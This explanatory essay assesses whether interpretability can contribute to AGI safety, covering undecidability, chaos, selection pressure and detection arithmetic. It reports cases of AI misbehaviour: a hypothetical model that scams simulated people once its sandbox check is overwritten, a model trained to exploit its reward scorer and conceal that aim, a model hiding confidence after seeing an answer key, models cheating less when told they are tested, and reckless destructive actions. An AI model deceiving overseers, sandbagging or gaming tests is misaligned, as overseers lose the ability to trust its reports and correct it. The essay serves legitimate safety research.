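*Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) states that no analysis of arbitrary programs can be sound, complete and decidable at once. A checker that always finishes must either approve some unsafe programs or reject some safe ones. Developers can use a checker that rejects some safe programs, or they can avoid needing the analysis. For example, whether an AI agent will stay within its refund limit is undecidable in general, but a company can make its payment system refuse refunds above the limit whatever the agent does.

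The same approach could apply to self-modification. An AGI could be allowed to adopt only changes that pass a strict check, though it would then have to forgo many harmless improvements. Ellen could reply that less cautious systems would outcompete it, and that a check on outputs does not cover their effects in the world. Both replies are reasonable, but the first depends on selection and the second on the difficulty of modelling the environment, and Rice's theorem is irrelevant to both.

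### How much prediction does control need?

In the twelfth entry, Ellen appeals to chaos, the amplification of differences too small to measure. The logistic map is a standard example. It turns one number between 0 and 1 into another:

x → 4x(1 − x)

On average, a small error in x doubles at each step. An error of 10⁻¹⁰ therefore grows to the order of 1 in about 33 steps, since 2³³ × 10⁻¹⁰ is about 0.86. Measuring x a thousand times more precisely gains only ten more steps. Yet the long-run behaviour is known exactly. From almost any starting point, the fraction of steps on which x lies below a given value a approaches

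(2/π) arcsin(√a)

About 20% of the time x is in the lowest tenth of the range, and about 6% of the time it is between 0.45 and 0.55, though nobody can forecast its value at step 100.

Controlling the map takes even less foresight. At x = ¾ the rule gives ¾ again, but any small deviation roughly doubles at each step. A controller that measures x to within 10⁻¹⁰ at every step and nudges it back can hold the deviation to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ indefinitely, without predicting more than one step ahead. It must still measure the right quantity promptly and be able to change it, so chaos makes Landry's requirements for sensing and action harder to meet, but not impossible.

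*What if Alignment is Not Enough?* discusses whether the world is more like a gas, whose pressure is predictable because the motions of its atoms average out, or more like three bodies in orbit, where small errors grow until the forecast is useless. A chaotic logistic map resembles both, because its exact values soon become unpredictable but their long-run frequencies are predictable. Those frequencies are stable because the map's rule is fixed, whereas AGI might change the world so much that past frequencies would be a poor guide.

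In *The limited upside of interpretability*, Peter S. Park draws on biology to argue that AGI will be hard to predict. A system is computationally irreducible if no simplified model can work out its future state faster than the system reaches it. Park thinks ecosystems are often irreducible because nobody can list in advance which features of an environment will matter, their parts interact in complex ways, and they can produce new kinds of states. Park expects the same of AGI in its environment. As a warning, Park cites the Human Brain Project, which cost $1.6 billion and, in Park's view, made little progress towards a causally accurate model of a brain. Park thinks coarse-grained models can still give robust predictions of limited scope, and that safety plans should rely on simple models of this kind, for example by restricting what an AGI is able to do.

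Ellen admired the post but preferred a stronger word for ecosystems, "uncomputable", because noise feeds chaotic processes that form new structures, so nobody could scan an ecosystem's parts and simulate it faithfully. In computer science, the word normally describes problems that no algorithm can solve, which is different from lacking precise enough data, as weather forecasters do. Ellen also allowed that "higher-level predictions" about an ecosystem's long-term outcomes are possible, citing Landry's work as an example. Ellen needs this exception because substrate-needs convergence is itself a coarse-grained prediction. But if such predictions are possible, unpredictability in detail cannot show that nobody could forecast a safe outcome.

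Replies under Park's post made much the same point. A commenter named Beth observed that people usefully predict one another from goals, habits and knowledge. Erik Jenner noted that someone who roughly understands the game-playing program AlphaZero can predict that it will win without knowing its moves. Another commenter thought that the term "computational irreducibility" presents a matter of degree as a yes-or-no property. Chemists predict unfamiliar cases fairly well and ecologists poorly, and it is hard to know in advance which group interpretability researchers will resemble. Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022) reached a compatible conclusion through technical analysis in *Setting the Demons Loose*, finding that irreducibility makes prediction impossible only by the strictest standards.

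Park agreed with Beth about humans, but doubted that researchers could read intentions from internal data. Park pointed out that biologists relied almost entirely on watching behaviour to work out that animals pursue sex rather than reproductive success itself. Biologists, Park added, still know little about which genes produce the drive. Beren, a commenter who had worked in neuroscience, listed advantages that AI researchers have over biologists. They know a network's exact wiring, learning rule and training data, and can record every activation, alter any part and repeat the experiment on identical copies. These advantages help considerably in studying the network, but they give no comparable access to the world around it, where Ellen expects the decisive effects.

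### Can fixed code hold off selection?

Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about the long-term future of AI, argued in 2012 that machines could resist evolution far better than animals do. They can compare redundant copies of their code and repair any differences. Suppose a machine stores each bit three times and uses the majority value. If each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping between checks, the majority is wrong about three times in a trillion.

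Ellen objected that this cannot work for AGI, which has to learn new code to adapt and so cannot keep matching an original. Shulman answered that Ellen had overstated the role of error-correcting codes, which allow the same programs to remain available for aeons and evaluate later changes but do not cover every change that might come from learning. Ellen then consulted Landry, who doubted that a preserved instruction could govern everything that had developed around it. Landry compared this to one person trying to direct 100,000 people all shouting in an auditorium. Ellen added that a single group might launch a version without the safeguards, and that this version would then spread faster.

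Shulman's point almost entirely rules out one source of variation, random copying errors. It doesn't rule out variation from learning and new hardware, which *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* also lists. A machine could in principle learn while one part of it stays fixed, but the fixed part must be able to assess the new code and enforce the result. These abilities correspond to two of Landry's six requirements, comparison and effective action, and accurate copying guarantees neither. Ellen's worry about a rival group concerns whether everyone would use the safeguards, rather than whether they work.

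One commenter on the later summary granted that the proofs might hold over infinite time, but thought that disaster would happen on a timescale that matters only if a superintelligence were incompetent enough to neglect monitoring its own parts. The summary's writer replied that the argument does not assume infinite time and that no allocation of resources could accomplish an impossible task. Another commenter agreed that some error is nearly inevitable but denied that small errors must build up to failure, because people run many systems with very low failure rates.

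Imperfect control makes eventual failure certain only if the risk does not fall fast enough. If the risk of extinction is the same every year, a 99% chance of surviving a million years requires a yearly risk of about one in 100 million. But the total risk never exceeds 2% if the yearly risk starts at 1% and halves every year.

Ellen expects it not to fall because selection never stops. But correction can continue too. In the earlier example of two program versions, the one with the 1% advantage dwindles if controllers remove 2% of its copies in every round, which they can do only if they recognise it. Step 5 therefore requires that harmful variants nobody recognises keep arising and spreading faster than controllers can learn to find them. Neither Ellen's post nor the later summary estimates either rate.

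## Does detecting some dangers count as a contribution to safety?

Even if harmful variants would eventually develop faster than anyone could control them, as Ellen and Landry believe, researchers might still use interpretability to catch another danger that would have killed people sooner. Ellen and the critics disagreed mainly about whether that would count as a contribution to long-term safety.

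Few interpretability researchers answered Ellen directly. Beren Millidge and Esben Kran replied to a similar post by Peter Park. Erik Jenner had also answered Park, and told Ellen that the same reply more or less applied, but admitted not having had time to read Ellen's whole post.

### Jenner's example and Ellen's conditions

Besides the comparison with AlphaZero, Jenner gave Park an example directly about safety. In it, researchers find a computation that seems to check whether the model is still in a training sandbox, a closed environment where its actions have no real effects. The result affects much of the rest of the network. When the researchers overwrite it, the model behaves very differently and, for instance, tries to scam the simulated people around it. They have a good reason not to release the model, even though they don't understand most of the network.

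Jenner called this picture unrealistically optimistic, but saw nothing in Park's arguments that ruled it out. Park preferred to experiment on AGI in secure facilities, like the laboratories that handle the most dangerous viruses. Jenner asked how an experimenter could recognise a deceptive model there without giving it a chance to act on its deception. Millidge wanted to combine the two approaches by scanning the model for deception while it ran in a secure environment. Park worried that an AGI could exploit the scanning tools to escape. Millidge thought this would be harder than escaping through ordinary outputs, partly because researchers can examine the weights before running the model. When Kran objected that the field had already produced new insights, Park clarified that progress was slow, "not zero".

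Ellen replied that Jenner had picked the easiest cases. An intention to kill and an explicit deception are about the most straightforward dangers anyone could hope to find. For a danger to be detectable enough to correct in the long run, Ellen thought it would have to meet six conditions:

1. The AGI's code represents the danger explicitly, in enough detail for someone to correct it.
2. The relevant details survive the compression that any interpretability tool performs, so that someone can compare them with a standard of safety.
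3. The tools catch virtually every instance over the long term.
4. The danger may be complicated but not chaotic.
5. It takes less complexity to model than the interpretability system has or could have.
6. The AGI does not modify itself.

For the third condition, Ellen wrote "a virtually 100% false negative rate". A false negative is a danger that the tools miss, so at that rate they would miss nearly all dangers. Ellen must have meant the opposite.

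The third condition is reasonable if a single missed plot is fatal. Tools that miss one plot in a thousand have a 63% chance of missing at least one of a thousand independent plots. But if developers shut the system down at the first plot they detect, and any plots they missed before then failed, repeated attempts help the developers. Tools that catch only half of all plots have a 99.9% chance of catching at least one of ten independent plots.

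Ellen bases the fifth condition on the good regulator theorem, a result from cybernetics which holds roughly that the simplest optimal controller of a system must behave as a model of that system. But detecting is easier than controlling, and a detector can be much simpler than what it detects, as a smoke alarm is much simpler than a fire. The sixth condition settles the question by definition, because Ellen expects any AGI to modify itself, so none of the dangers it poses could qualify.

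### The exchange with Carl Shulman

One LessWrong commenter compared Ellen's argument to dismissing antibiotics because many infections aren't bacterial. That reasoning wouldn't persuade anyone who thought bacterial infections were a major risk. The analogy works if patients who survive the bacterial infection have a fair chance of living, but Ellen thinks they also have a second disease that is always fatal.

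Carl Shulman put the objection more strongly after Ellen linked to the post in a separate discussion about whether people worried about AGI could find allies in movements concerned with privacy and jobs. He called it "prima facie absurd" to think that discovering a plot by AI models to overthrow humanity would not help to avert it. He argued that such a discovery could justify a moratorium on building larger models and would persuade sceptics far better than speculation does. He added that removing deliberate deception would let people work with more capable AI on better safety measures.

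Ellen answered that detecting open plots matters little if AGI would kill everyone by a less direct route. Shulman compared this to seeing no value in stopping a nuclear attack because the enemy might later attack with nanotechnology. Ellen replied that a doomsday device that kills in only some of the possible ways is still lethal, and that people should not build it. Ellen allowed that detection would matter if researchers caught the plot in time and everyone immediately agreed on an effective moratorium, but considered this extremely unlikely.

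This reply fits awkwardly with Ellen's wish for people to agree not to build AGI, since evidence of an actual plot would surely make such an agreement more likely. Ellen could object that reassuring results would be more common than alarming ones and would make agreement harder. But that objection is about interpretability's net effect, and in making it Ellen would concede that interpretability could contribute to safety.

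### How likely is the undetectable route?

A simple invented example shows what the dispute depends on. Let p be the probability that AGI would kill everyone through a plot of a detectable kind, and d the probability that researchers detect such a plot in time to stop it. Let q be the probability of death by a route that no tool can detect. If the two routes are independent, then

risk = 1 − (1 − p(1 − d))(1 − q)

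With p = 0.3 and q = 0.2, the risk without any detection is 0.44. With d = 0.8, it falls to about 0.25. The reduction is pd(1 − q), so it shrinks as q grows. At q = 0.9 the same tools lower the risk by only 2.4 percentage points, and at q = 1 they don't lower it at all.

Ellen's "cannot" therefore requires q to be 1 or very close to it. Substrate-needs convergence is supposed to establish this, so the claim about interpretability is only as strong as that thesis. The value of q also depends on the time period. It could be 1 over a million years but small over the next thirty, and stopping a plot would then give people decades to look for a solution.

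Shulman's moratorium would make q depend on detection. If q is 1 unless people stop building AGI, and an exposed plot has a 10% chance of making them stop for good, the chance of survival is 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.1, or 2.4%, instead of zero.

### Could partial detection make things worse?

Ellen also thinks that false confidence and "align-washing" make interpretability harmful on balance. When Shulman argued that removing deception would allow people to work with more capable AI, Ellen saw this as reasoning that developers would use to justify a smaller safety margin. Ellen's example of "align-washing" was OpenAI's Microscope, a public collection of images that show what individual neurons respond to. Ellen thought OpenAI had promoted these attractive pictures as progress towards aligning its models.

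False confidence can outweigh the benefit of detection, but in the invented example it would have to be severe. The gain would disappear only if the tools made companies careless enough to raise q from 0.2 to about 0.4. Nobody has measured this effect. Whether it occurs depends on what companies would have done without interpretability, and they might have gone ahead based on behavioural tests alone.

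The thirteenth entry on Ellen's list gives a more technical reason for expecting harm: "Correcting internals for detectable misalignments is selecting for undetectable misalignments." How serious this is depends on the method of correction. Suppose that of every 100 models a developer trains, 20 would have a detectable fault, 5 a hidden one and 75 none. A developer who discards every model that fails inspection is left with 80, of which 5 have a hidden fault. The share of models with a hidden fault has risen from 5% to 6.25%, as Ellen would expect, but the share with any fault has fallen from 25% to 6.25%. Training more models and discarding those that fail does not raise that share, as long as the training process stays the same.

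The result is worse if, during training, the developer penalises models for whatever the detector finds. If training repairs half of the 20 detectable faults and hides the other half, 15 of the 100 models end up with hidden faults, and the detector no longer finds anything wrong with any of them. If training hides all 20, it repairs nothing and the developer loses the warning. Astral Codex Ten explains that a model penalised for using a concept during training can learn to store it somewhere the detector does not cover. Ellen's point is therefore a good reason to keep some detectors out of training, but it does not count against using them to decide which models to release.

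### What audits have found

In a 2023 critique, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie raised a more practical doubt about whether anyone would find interpretability useful. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, had listed 20 ways the field might reduce risk from AI, and Segerie disagreed with most of them. Segerie had never seen anyone in industry use Grad-CAM, a well-known method for highlighting the parts of an image that influence a network's answer. Segerie also objected that interpretability tends to explain phenomena only after people have discovered them by other means.

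An audit is a fair test of that last objection, because the auditors don't know what they will find. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, including a supposed liking for recipes with chocolate in them. They also trained it not to reveal this aim. Four teams who did not know the aim then had three days to investigate the model. Three found it, using sparse autoencoders, behavioural tests and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send the model prompts, and failed. This shows that access to more than a model's behaviour can help a great deal, but it doesn't show how much interpretability contributed, since the successful teams also had the training data. All four teams also knew there was something to look for.

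In 2026 Anthropic used such methods on models it meant to deploy. In the system card (safety report) for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic described the methods as experimental. They included attribution graphs and "activation oracles", which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

The card for Claude Mythos Preview followed in April. In one case described by Astral Codex Ten, the model came across the answer key to a question it was working on, then gave the correct answer but expressed low confidence in it. A second model, trained to put activations into words, produced a description in which too much confidence would "look suspicious". Anyone who saw only the answer would have thought it honest and rather modest. *Section 4a*, a summary of the card's alignment assessment, lists this as part of a pattern. Anthropic's researchers regularly found representations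 of rule-breaking and concealment while the model was misbehaving, even when its written reasoning gave no sign of them. They found no coherent misaligned goals.

### Models that recognise a test

Anthropic also ran an experiment much like the one Jenner had imagined. Its researchers built a linear probe, a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to a concept, to detect when the model recognised that it was being tested. Astral Codex Ten reports that the probe indicated Mythos Preview recognised tests between 8% and 17% of the time. The researchers then suppressed this representation and repeated the tests. The model became modestly more willing to follow harmful instructions and assist misuse, while deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. The effect on deception was still larger than in recent earlier models. It was also among the issues that staff had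 discussed most, according to a review of the draft card that Mythos Preview wrote at Anthropic's request.

Jenner's scenario had therefore become a practical experiment within four years, but its result is hard to interpret. Astral Codex Ten notes that nobody knows whether the researchers suppressed 1% of the model's awareness or all of it, so the model might behave differently if it were entirely unaware of being tested. An increase in misbehaviour is still informative, but finding no increase might only mean that the suppression was incomplete. Anthropic also made its tests less obvious, which requires no access to the model's internals.

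Models' ability to recognise tests has remained a problem. In November 2026 cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, examined the figures on test awareness in Claude Mythos 5.2. To produce these figures, an AI investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript of a behavioural audit, and a judge model scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the investigator's evidence links awareness of being tested to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures can't be compared with the earlier 8–17%, which came from a probe and did not require any effect on the model's choices. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which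 direction.

An experiment that required no access to internals gave a clearer answer for a related model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempts models to cheat, with and without a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of attempts to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The work took a few days and used one artificial environment. peralice tried only one change to the prompt because such measurements are expensive, and calls the results very tentative. Still, the experiment measured the kind of effect that cheema found missing from Anthropic's card. Interpretability is more useful when a model recognises a test without a hint, because an experimenter then has no line to remove.

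### Have the findings affected releases?

Interpretability now has a formal place in some of Anthropic's decisions. According to *Section 4a*, the company introduced a 24-hour period of alignment testing before it made Mythos Preview available in its internal agentic tools, and interpretability staff were on the team involved. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), one argument against severe hidden misalignment rests on the alignment assessment, while others rest on experience with earlier models and on how the company trained the current ones. One limitation Anthropic lists is that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

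It is much less clear whether a finding from a model's internals has ever delayed a release or made one easier. The best-documented change in Anthropic's overall judgement came from its models' behaviour instead. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" rather than "very low". As in its August report, it attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recently disclosed incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

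The system cards fit Ellen's description of align-washing only in part. A company that wanted reassuring pictures would be unlikely to publish evidence that its models conceal things. However, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 despite reporting in the June card that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions while its internals indicated awareness that they were transgressive. Anthropic also reported that the model behaved better than other developers' models. Ellen could say that detailed disclosure makes such a release look more responsible than it is, but it also gives outside critics such as cheema something specific to challenge.

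### One defence among several

Nanda later agreed with part of Ellen's conclusion. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Nanda gave up an argument that many researchers had found compelling, that a deceptive AI can fake its behaviour much more easily than its thoughts. Nanda still considered behaviour an unreliable guide, but thought researchers had not held interpretability to the same standard. Superposition and the errors of existing tools prevent confident conclusions even about a model that is not trying to hide anything. Nanda suggested roughly defining high reliability as a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, and did not expect human researchers to reach it for superintelligence by any method without a major breakthrough. Large numbers of AIs doing research might achieve one, though Nanda felt unable to predict what they would find.

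Unlike Ellen, Nanda wants the work to continue. Dangerous systems will probably exist before superintelligence does, and Nanda thinks interpretability would be worth the investment if it helped control them, even if it added nothing later. It would be one of several defences, and not Nanda's first choice. Nanda expected quicker results from reading models' written reasoning, and suggested setting traps for models and questioning many copies separately to find inconsistencies.

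The case for combining defences depends on whether they fail in the same situations. Two detectors that each miss 20% of plots will together miss 4% if their failures are independent, but still 20% if they always miss the same ones. Even with complete independence, it would take five such detectors to reach Nanda's 99.9%. The Mythos Preview findings are encouraging because the model's internals sometimes revealed concealment that its written reasoning did not. But Ellen's undetectable route would defeat every detector.

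Much of the field has moved in Nanda's direction. Astral Codex Ten recounts that attempts to use the maps from sparse autoencoders for practical tasks, such as detecting lies, generally did no better than simpler methods, and that researchers gave up hope of finding a single technique to explain everything. In December 2025 Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it was turning away from complete reverse engineering and would judge its methods by how well they performed on specific safety problems.
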